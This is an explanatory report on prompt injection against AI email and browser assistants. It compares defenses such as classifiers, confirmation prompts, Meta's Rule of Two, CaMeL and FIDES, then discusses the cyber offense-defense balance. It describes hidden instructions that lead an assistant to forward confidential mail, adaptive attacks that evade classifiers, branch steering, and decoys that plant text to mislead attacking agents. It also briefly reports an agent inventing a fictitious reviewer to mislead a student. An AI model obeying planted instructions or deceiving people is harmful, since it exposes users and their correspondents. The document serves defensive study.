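A product can also leak data in ways that a benchmark doesn't test. The gap that Ayush Paul found in the Claude chatbot's limits on web addresses became public in the same month as the Opus 5 results. The 129 browser scenarios could have revealed it only if one of them had tested that way of sending data out.

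## Which safeguards still work when the attacker can keep trying?

Some safeguards, such as training against known attacks and filters that look for suspicious text, make an assistant less likely to follow planted instructions. Others limit what the assistant can do once someone has misled it. If the employee's assistant has no access to the salary files, no email, however well written, can make it reveal them.

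Limits on what the assistant can access matter more when an automated attacker can keep trying. If a better filter cuts the attacker's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker can roughly restore its original odds by making ten times as many attempts. If the employee instead closes off 90% of her files to the assistant, the expected loss also falls by about 90%, and extra attempts don't undo that. Repeated attempts can greatly improve an attacker's odds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which an attacker misled in 4.7% of coding tests with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

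David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which a misled model gives the attacker direct use of every tool it can call. He recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program code that applies the same rule whatever the model has read. Such code can also have flaws, like the gap Ayush Paul found in Claude's limits on web addresses, but programmers can patch them.

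### Classifiers, confirmation and logged-out browsing

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories, to label all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's context as safe or suspicious. The classifiers check for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and Claude behaves differently when they detect an attack.

Because a classifier is a model, an attacker can keep revising a text until it gets past both the classifier and the assistant. In the 2025 tests of published defenses, adaptive attacks beat three of four detectors in at least 90% of cases. A stricter classifier setting catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. If the employee receives 200 emails a day, a 1% false alarm rate means two daily interruptions over harmless mail.

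Classifiers help most when the attacker has to practice on the live service. David C expects most attackers to need several tries, so he recommends logging failed tool calls and responding to them as possible early signs of an attack. Those signs won't appear while an attacker practices on a private copy of the assistant.

Confirmation requests require a person to approve an action before the model takes it. For example, OpenAI designs its browser agent to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. If the employee reads each request carefully, she can stop an attack that has fooled every model. But people who see many requests start approving them by habit, which security researchers call confirmation fatigue. An assistant that answers 15 meeting invitations may ask her to approve 15 replies, and the twelfth may be the harmful one. The attacker can also influence what she sees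 if the confirmation request includes text from the malicious email.

Logged-out browsing keeps the agent out of the user's accounts, so no number of attempts will extract mail from them. OpenAI recommends it whenever a task doesn't need those accounts, and otherwise suggests logging in only to the sites the task requires. But logged-out browsing rules out much of what people want an assistant for. The employee can have a logged-out agent compare hotels but not answer her mail. A malicious page can still give that agent false information, or try to extract whatever she typed into her request.

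OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions and to avoid broad ones, such as asking an agent to review all their mail and take "whatever action is needed". A narrow request makes it harder for planted text to pass as part of the task. It doesn't remove any of the agent's permissions, though, so it only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea of limits into a test that a developer can apply to a whole design. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

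- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but also covers agents that change things, because they can do damage without sending any data out. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

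Meta's example is an email assistant much like the employee's. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, or keep it away from real private data. A third option is to let it read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only this third option suits the employee, who needs answers to mail from strangers, but she would have to either limit the assistant to a short list of recipients or respond to a stream of confirmation requests.

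An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For instance, it might search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The order matters because the web text is still in its context and could mislead it.

Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also treats each property as all or nothing, so an assistant that may send anything to anyone counts the same as one that may send a stranger only the word "yes". Researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft have designed systems that can distinguish between such cases.

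### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the mail

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers are stored in variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

This protects the choice of steps but not the data that passes through them. Suppose the employee asks her assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes might get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant would then follow the planned steps but send the document to the wrong person.

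Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this problem. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the Python language. It hasn't seen any untrusted content at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
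3. When the program needs something from an email or a file, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. These tags are called capabilities, and values derived from a tagged value carry the tags too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If Bob's address came from an untrusted file, the policy can block the message or ask the employee to approve it.

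The model that writes the program never reads the email, so no email can add a step to the program. An email can still change the values the program uses, but the policies limit which values each tool will accept. Neither safeguard depends on a model recognizing an attack, so cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which it won't be if someone has persuaded her to paste in hostile text. It also assumes correct tags and sensible policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users can write and maintain those policies, since he finds it hard himself after two decades of work on application security.

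Researchers measure how such designs affect agents' performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

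CaMeL can't easily handle a request such as "do what Ana asks in her email", because the steps are in the email and CaMeL plans before reading it. It also doesn't try to stop an email from producing a false summary. The CaMeL paper shows that private information can also leak indirectly, for instance when an outsider can tell from an error that the program stopped partway through.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

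*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the assistant plan as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each type. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read both sources may read the result. If the employee, her manager and Bob may read one file, and the employee, her manager and an accountant may read another, the readers of a combined summary are

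{employee, manager, Bob} ∩ {employee, manager, accountant} = {employee, manager}.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call, using two basic policies. The first allows the assistant to take a consequential action, such as changing a password, only if the decision to do so came from trusted data. The second allows it to send data only to people on that data's list of readers. A developer can require both for the same tool.

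Labels alone would make an assistant nearly useless. As soon as it read one stranger's email, everything in its context would count as untrusted, and it could take no consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore puts the untrusted text into a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can then do one of three things:

- It can pass the variable unopened to a tool, for example to forward an email the user asked it to forward.
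- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents.
- It can open the variable, after which the context becomes untrusted and the policies block many actions.

The answer to a question about untrusted text can contain instructions too, so FIDES can restrict the answer's form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three. An attacker may be able to decide whether the answer is yes or no, but can't fit a command into it. A policy can therefore let the planner act on such an answer.

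FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data doesn't flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. An observer might still infer something about the data from which tools the assistant calls, or in what order. Costa and colleagues considered ruling that out too, but doing so would essentially prohibit the assistant from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data.

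In tests on AgentDojo, attackers succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on. These counts exclude cases the benchmark wrongly scored as successes. The test was easier than real use, because the researchers labeled a type of data untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company labeling its own mail and files wouldn't know all of those places in advance, and an attack through data it had wrongly marked as trusted could get past the checks.

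The table shows the share of tasks that agents using the GPT-4o model completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with about 84% for the unprotected agent. Some tasks failed by design, since many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies exist to prevent. Other failures came from the model's mistakes with variables, which a stronger model made less often. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

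### Successors and deployments in 2026

A policy that blocks too much leaves the user to approve each blocked action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the planning model what the policies are, so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that asked before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall.

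PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. Fewer questions should reduce confirmation fatigue, but each answer matters more, because a user who vouches for a malicious email lets it direct every later step.

Other researchers have tried to catch bad plans earlier. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check a CaMeL program before it runs. Their system converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then tests the map against rules such as this one:

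Always (send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data)

If any path breaks a rule, the system sends that path to the planning model and prompts it for a new plan. This avoids running a long task that would fail at the last step. The system can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. The map simplifies loops, so the system sometimes rejects a safe plan.

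Computer-use agents are harder to protect because a click at a certain point on a screen might log the user in or delete a file, whereas a tool that sends email has a clear meaning that a policy can refer to. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it might meet, such as a cookie banner. These plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

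An attacker can't add steps to such a plan, but can influence which branch the agent takes. For example, a page might disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner so that the agent clicks on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the screen against the page's code and against a second model, and showed how attackers could defeat both checks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) instead describes COBRA, a system that gives each branch a fixed list of the sites and tools it may use. Nothing the agent reads while working can extend that list, so an attacker who steers the agent into the wrong branch gains only what that branch permits.

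Some of this work has reached products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for companies, says that a valid login shows that an agent may enter a system, but not which actions it may take there. A toolkit protects an assistant only if the assistant's developer labels the data properly, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

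There is still little evidence on how well these designs resist adaptive attackers. The same paper reports a small test of Progent, a defense that checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to get around it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The test used one small model and a single adaptive attack, and the researchers' company builds security tools on the same principle. A more persistent attacker might look for ways to do harm using only permitted actions, which nobody in this test tried.

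### One hostile email, three setups

Suppose the employee asks her assistant to answer her meeting requests, and one of them, like the vendor's email in Anthropic's hypothetical case, contains hidden instructions to forward her confidential mail to an outsider.

In the simplest setup, the assistant's only defense is its model's training. It will probably ignore the attacker's instructions, since attacks on the best current models rarely work on the first try. But the attacker can send another version, or send the same one to thousands of people. When one attempt works, the attacker can do anything the assistant can, including forwarding the user's confidential mail, writing to her colleagues in her name and deleting the evidence.

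The second setup adds a classifier and a confirmation request before each message leaves. Suppose the model follows 1% of such emails, the classifier misses 10% and the employee approves 20% of harmful requests without noticing. If these failures are independent, the attack works once in 5,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002). But an attacker that practices on similar models might raise the first two figures to 50% each, and the attack would then work one time in 20. The employee would then be the strongest layer, since she still stops 80% of the harmful requests that reach her.

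If the user approves the message, the attacker gets whatever it contains, which could still be her confidential mail. If she always refuses, the attacker can try for something that doesn't require confirmation, such as a false summary of a contract or a small leak through a web address the assistant opens.

In the third setup, the planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a plan to ask a quarantined model whether each email proposes a meeting and, if so, when. The assistant can check whether she is free at that time and send a fixed reply to the sender. It has no tool for forwarding mail and can't open any other file during the task. David C mentions the simple principle that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text, which leads to much the same design. For example, a model processing a stranger's email could ask the employee for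 a meeting but couldn't read her other mail.

The quarantined model might obey the hidden instructions, but it can now return only a yes or no and a time. The attacker can still get a reply, which reveals whether the user is free at that time, and a long series of requests could reveal her schedule for the week. Her calendar is private, so a strict policy would block even this reply unless its designer had allowed that disclosure or the assistant asked her first. The attacker might also waste her time with false meetings. If the quarantined model reads several emails together, the hostile one might cause it to overlook a real request.

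This assistant is also less useful to the employee, because it can't write a warm reply to an old client or attach the agenda someone asked for. Each extra ability needs another permission, which gives the attacker another target.

### Misleading the attacker's agent

An automated attacker is also an agent that reads text written by its victims. When it breaks into a computer, it has to open files and read error messages to decide what to do next. A defender can plant text in those files and messages, just as an attacker plants it in an email.

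Researchers at AI Now, an institute that studies the social effects of AI, demonstrated this kind of exposure in agents working for a defender. They asked coding agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check unfamiliar software for security problems, and instructions hidden in the software got the agents to run harmful code on the user's computer. An attacker's agent faces a similar risk when it examines a victim's software.

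In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese proposed using planted instructions against attacking agents. Their system, Mantis, sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent attacks a decoy, Mantis plants text in the decoy's responses to keep the agent busy with useless work or make it compromise the machine it is running on. Mantis succeeded in more than 95% of their experiments. The attacking agents used models from 2024, and newer models resist planted instructions much better, so the success rate could be much lower today.

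The law treats the two aims differently. Companies have long used decoys on their own networks, but taking over an attacker's machine generally means entering someone else's computer without permission. That is a crime in the US and the UK, even if the owner attacked first. The machine's owner may also be innocent, because attackers often work through computers they have broken into.

The defender also has to know where the attacking agent will look, and planted text could mislead the defender's own agents if they read the same files. An attacker can use a design like CaMeL to separate its agent's plan from what the agent reads. The defender also can't be sure where a misled agent will go next. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, a false clue led a Mythos 5 agent to go after an uninvolved developer. A decoy that sends an agent away from one company could cause the same kind of mistake.

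### Whether to deploy

AI Now advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, including outside services. The employee's assistant fits that description. Like David C, AI Now thinks developers can't fix the problem inside the model. It doesn't see human oversight as a remedy either, because people in a hurry tend to trust the agent and approve what it proposes.

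Anthropic and OpenAI agree that the problem isn't solved. Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" in the announcement that opened its browser extension to all Max plan subscribers. It argued that training, classifiers and human testing had together lowered the risk enough for release. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which people also never fully eliminate. It expects that finding attacks early and adding layers of protection will make them harder and more expensive. It wants users to trust the agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security.

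Each side has evidence for a different claim. AI Now's demonstration proves that a determined attacker can turn current agents against their users, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The developers' tests estimate how often known kinds of attack succeed, but they can't put a limit on what a better attacker would achieve. The developers also profit from wider use of their agents.

David C accepts that organizations will build on language models, and asks them to limit what a misled model can do. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also thinks companies could repeat the history of attacks on website databases if they add AI to most of their products first and consider prompt injection later. By the time those attacks peaked around 2010, many sites already depended on databases and few had protected them,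 and a decade of data leaks followed.

By his test, the employee's assistant in the third setup is easy to defend, since the most a stranger can learn is when she is free. The assistant in the first setup is hard to defend if her mailbox holds medical records or merger plans. A breach would also harm the people who wrote those messages, and nobody asked them whether an assistant could read their mail.

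## Does automation help attackers or defenders more?

Limits on an assistant reduce the harm an attack can do, but they also make the assistant less useful. How strict the limits need to be depends partly on whether AI improves attack or defense faster. Researchers discuss this in terms of the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent one.

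In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) explains that "offense-defense balance" can refer to money, damage, political influence or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Someone who says that AI favors attackers may therefore mean that break-ins get cheaper, that they do more harm, or only that everyone has to put up with more security checks. Lohn collected nine existing arguments for each side and expects AI to strengthen some and weaken others.

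### Why defense might gain more

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, argues in *Deception and Detection* (2025) that automation helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to deceive, entering a system unnoticed and misusing it, while a defender has to detect the intruder. Maschmeyer argues that AI models are better suited to detection because they are good at recognizing patterns but struggle with creative deception.

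In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI lets an attacker try more break-ins in less time but doesn't make the attacker more likely to reach a particular goal without being caught. Large organizations also have more data to search for signs of intruders. He therefore expects the defender's advantage to be greatest when governments spy on big, well-funded targets.

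He tests the argument on three cases:

- In June 2025, an AI system from the startup XBOW topped the rankings on HackerOne, a site where hackers report flaws. It had submitted almost 1,000, but a researcher who looked at its profile found that many were basic.
- The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude failed against most of its roughly 30 targets. It relied almost entirely on known tools, which well-equipped defenders can detect.
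- In February 2026, a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The group needed over 1,000 prompts to guide the models, and a month earlier human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much.

These cases fit the theory, but all of them came before Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, which are much better at building exploits. Models may also have become better at deceiving people. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, an agent invented a second reviewer, which made a student doubt his own correct conclusion.

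Maschmeyer still held his view after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he writes that Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intruders almost instantly, because they took 17,600 actions in four days. But if so, the attack apparently continued for some time afterward, and detection helps only if the defender can then stop the attack.

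Maschmeyer's argument is also weaker for assistants, because the attacker has to deceive a model rather than a person. AI is already good at that. GPT-Red misled GPT-5.1 far more often than human contestants did. Maschmeyer says that AI models are prone to fall for deception and recommends that defenders exploit this weakness in agents that attack them. He doesn't discuss personal assistants, but his reasoning suggests that a company that gives an AI assistant access to its mail adds a target that is easy to deceive.

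Lohn's research center at Georgetown University, CSET, makes a more cautious case for defense. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them and slow intruders down. CSET concludes that defenders could use these delays to gain more from AI than attackers do, provided AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. It considers that advantage "far from guaranteed". It also warns that AI components could gather too much information or control in one place. That concern applies to an assistant connected to someone's mail, files and calendar.

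### Why offense might gain more

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, agrees that AI has so far helped defenders on balance. AI can watch a large network around the clock and respond as fast as an automated attack moves. Defenders can also share what they learn, while attackers have to work in secret. But CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives three reasons why this could change.

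Automation could help attackers more for three reasons. First, older security programs cost almost nothing to run, but the best AI results often require a lot of computing power. A defender has to pay for that power across everything it protects, while an attacker can spend it on one promising target. Second, AI may eventually automate whole attacks, including the months of preparation that slow down sophisticated operations today. Third, AI is unreliable, and a mistake by a defender's AI may shut down the defender's own business, whereas an attacker can usually try again.

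Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks attackers and defenders differ mainly in the kind of work they do. He borrows a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes Chismon's examples. An attacker has to work out whether a weakness can be exploited and how to avoid notice. A defender needs money to replace an old server, a time when it can be switched off for patching, and approval for a change that might break something, none of which AI can supply.

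Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, but that coordinated work could eventually give defenders the advantage. They reviewed each step of attack and defense for evidence that AI was already in use, and found large-scale use in phishing and other attacks on people. Most AI-driven attacks on software were still research demonstrations, and defenders had barely begun to use AI to sort and repair flaws. The finding about repair is already out of date, because AI now finds and patches flaws in large numbers.

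The National Academies similarly conclude that an attacker can combine finding a flaw, building an exploit and writing a deceptive message into fewer steps, while checking alarms and coordinating repairs are harder to speed up. In the long run, defenders could use AI to test, monitor and repair their systems continuously. Seeing their own systems from the inside would give them an advantage that attackers can't easily copy.

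Maschmeyer also expects attackers to do well at first, while defenders are slow to adopt AI. The disagreement is therefore more about how long the attackers' advantage will last, and which defenders will reach the safer period that might follow, than about the direction of change.

So far, the evidence on whether attacks have increased is mixed. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites a report that several measures of cybercrime had roughly doubled since 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such increases could also come from better detection.

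### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a simple mathematical model to show how, as both sides invest more, attackers could benefit first and defenders later. Better AI has a similar effect to more investment, since it lets each side find more flaws for the same money.

Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker spends effort A and the defender spends effort D, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. A flaw counts as a zero-day only if the attacker has found it and the defender hasn't. The expected number of zero-days is

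min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance the defender missed each one | Expected zero-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
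| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. The overlap grows as both search more, until the defender has found most of the flaws too. The effort an attacker needs to find a zero-day, a flaw the defender has missed, also rises steeply as the defender gets close to finding them all. For example, if a system has ten flaws and the defender has found five, an attacker has to find two to expect one zero-day, but if the defender has found nine, the attacker has to find all ten.

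The model makes three simplifying assumptions:

- The flaws one side finds are unrelated to the flaws the other side finds.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the search.
- Each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, until none are left.

It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, as if every user installed the patch immediately. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds if the two sides' discoveries overlap or if flaws get harder to find. But if flaws get harder to find, the defender might never reach the turning point. In Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, each additional flaw could take twice as many machines to find, and at that rate a defender may run out of money with many flaws still undiscovered.

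The model also assumes that defenders invest. If the defender's effort stays at one while the attacker's rises from one to ten, the expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to nine and never falls. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) think most companies are closer to this case than to a race between equals.

### Checking success

Chismon's argument depends on attackers getting a clear signal when an attack works, which they usually do with exploits. The same signal helps defenders find flaws but is much less useful for repairing them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, many AI-written patches passed every automated check but were still wrong. The evidence from software therefore supports the view that an exploit is easier to verify than a repair.

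A complete break-in is harder to check. CNAS points out that a program can't easily determine whether one step inside a network brings an intruder closer to the goal. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people had to check Claude's results. An intruder also gets no signal confirming that nobody has noticed.

Attackers and defenders can both check whether a simulated attack on an assistant worked, for instance by looking for a forwarded file. The provider can learn more than an outsider because it can read the assistant's reasoning and run as many private tests as its resources allow. But it can't test a retrained model on every email a stranger might write, so it may not know whether retraining fixed the problem or only the examples it tried.

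Limits in ordinary program code are easier to check. A developer can inspect the rule that keeps a calendar tool from sending files, and the rule applies to every email, including those nobody has thought of. The software record suggests that an assistant's provider gains most from automated testing when the protection is code. This is an inference. The rule could also still contain a bug or allow too much.

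### Whether flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model favors defenders only if they can find most of the flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay by a coauthor of Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos, argues that AI makes this possible for the first time. Human experts could examine only a small part of the world's software, and fuzzing took a lot of work to set up, but AI can read almost any source code. The essay estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed, so no later model would find as many old flaws there.

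CNAS considers the supply of flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible, at least with current ways of writing it. Anthropic's September tests fit that view better, because its models still caused crashes in most trials on OSS-Fuzz software with all known flaws patched. This shows that even heavily tested software still has undiscovered flaws. But many of the crashes may have been minor, so the result doesn't disprove an estimate about severe flaws.

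Developers also keep adding new code. Suppose a program gains ten flaws a month and its maintainers remove 20% of the existing flaws each month. The total settles at 50, where ten new flaws balance ten repairs. If AI doubles both the number of new flaws and the share that maintainers remove, the total stays at 50. If it doubles only the new flaws, the total climbs to 100.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this idea in more detail. In the model, when AI made attacks and the arrival of flaws four times faster but left repairs unchanged, successful attacks grew disproportionately. The inputs were illustrative, so the result shows how these factors interact but doesn't predict what will happen.

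An assistant's weaknesses are harder to find and fix completely than a program's. There is no list of all the texts that might mislead a model, and retraining lowers attackers' success rate without guaranteeing that any particular kind of attack will fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are sufficient, though not strictly necessary, for growing investment to eventually favor the defender. Two of them are that a defender can cover every point of attack and that full coverage of a point stops attacks there. A model's own judgment doesn't clearly meet either condition, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern for assistants.

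Missile defense may be a better comparison. Garfinkel and Dafoe use it as an example in which growth on both sides probably keeps favoring attackers. If A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor has a chance P of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the target, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their numbers, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. A filter on an assistant's email can behave similarly. If the filter misses 10% of malicious emails and the assistant obeys 1% of those that get through, 1,000 emails lead to one success on average and 10,000 lead to ten, or more if the attacker also improves the emails.

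An assistant has few enough tools that a developer can write a rule for each one, which is impossible for every text an attacker might send. If the assistant has eight tools, an automated attacker that writes a million emails still faces the same eight rules. Good limits on tools could therefore restore the conditions under which defenders eventually benefit in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Applying the model to assistants in this way is an inference, and nobody has yet tested it with strong adaptive attacks.

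Users keep connecting new tools and data to their assistants. An assistant that reads outside text from three sources and can send information out in two ways has six possible routes for a leak. Adding one more source and one more way out raises that to twelve. Each addition may be reasonable, but the provider can't test every combination its customers might create.

### How fast repairs spread

A patch protects only those who install it, and it can show an attacker where the flaw was. In a modified version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, the attacker and the defender each find eight of a program's ten flaws, and the defender issues patches for the eight it found. A user who installs them faces 1.6 zero-days on average, while a user who doesn't may face 9.6 usable flaws, because the attacker can also learn about flaws from the patches.

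Delays before a patch exists also hurt the defender. Suppose a defender finds eight of ten flaws but repairs only one of them, roughly the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that maintainers had patched by November. An attacker who also finds eight can expect about seven to be usable, nearly as many as if the defender had repaired none. Finding flaws faster therefore doesn't help the defender much unless repairs speed up too.

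Healey cites an average of 243 days for organizations to patch a flaw and says the time from disclosure to first confirmed exploitation has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years. These figures probably overstate the danger to a typical organization, because attackers never use most flaws. Still, Healey, who worked through the computer worms of the early 2000s, expects a similar period soon. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm spread so fast that it scanned over 90% of the internet within ten minutes. It didn't need to deceive anyone because so many machines had the same flaw.

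Faster patching is one of Maschmeyer's conditions for a defensive advantage. If bureaucracy keeps defenders from using what AI finds, he accepts that attackers may win even though the technology suits defense better.

Hosted assistants have an advantage because a provider can test a change in private and give it to every user at once, without showing attackers what changed. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that this removes one of the defender's worst delays, though that evidence doesn't compare assistants directly.

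The advantage covers only what the provider controls. The provider can't always fix a connector on a customer's machine or remove a permission that a company granted by mistake. Centralization also carries the risk that CSET describes. An attacker who gets into the provider's systems could reach many people's data at once, and a bad update would affect everyone as quickly as a good one.

### Who gets the best models

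In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers do worse when both sides find the same flaws. If each side finds five of ten flaws, the attacker can expect 2.5 zero-days when the discoveries are unrelated and none when they are identical. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* suggests that attackers and defenders who examine the same code with the same model would find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders.

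CNAS asks whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones do. If so, a defender with the best model has little to fear from an attacker with a weaker one. The AI Cyber Challenge suggests that the overlap is only partial, because the seven systems together found more planted flaws than the winner did alone, and ordinary fuzzers found two that all seven missed. Some flaws were missed because systems broke down, so better engineering might increase the overlap. For now, a defender is safer using several methods than relying on one strong model.

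Staged access is meant to give defenders the better models first. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 95% of advanced offensive-security tasks, while OpenAI's standard models completed 2% or less. The gap may come largely from the standard models refusing the tasks. Even so, access to GPT-5.6-Cyber would help a vetted defender a great deal.

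Restrictions can also block the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyze the break-in, the models' safeguards stopped the work, and Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-weight models. Some defenders will not have passed a vetting process before an attack begins.

A defender may not always need the best model. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model running on the defender's own machines protected computer networks about as well as a leading model did. In one complex scenario, the small model detected the attacker ten times faster. If that holds outside experiments, small organizations could defend some of their systems cheaply. But because the experiments were about defending networks, they can't show whether a small model would resist prompt injection as well as a large one.

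For assistants, a provider such as OpenAI has a strong private attack model and full access to the model it is protecting. Ordinary users benefit from this without having to qualify for anything. Outsiders can still attack effectively with public models, as the Gemini 4 Argon attacks in the agent-swarm study showed.

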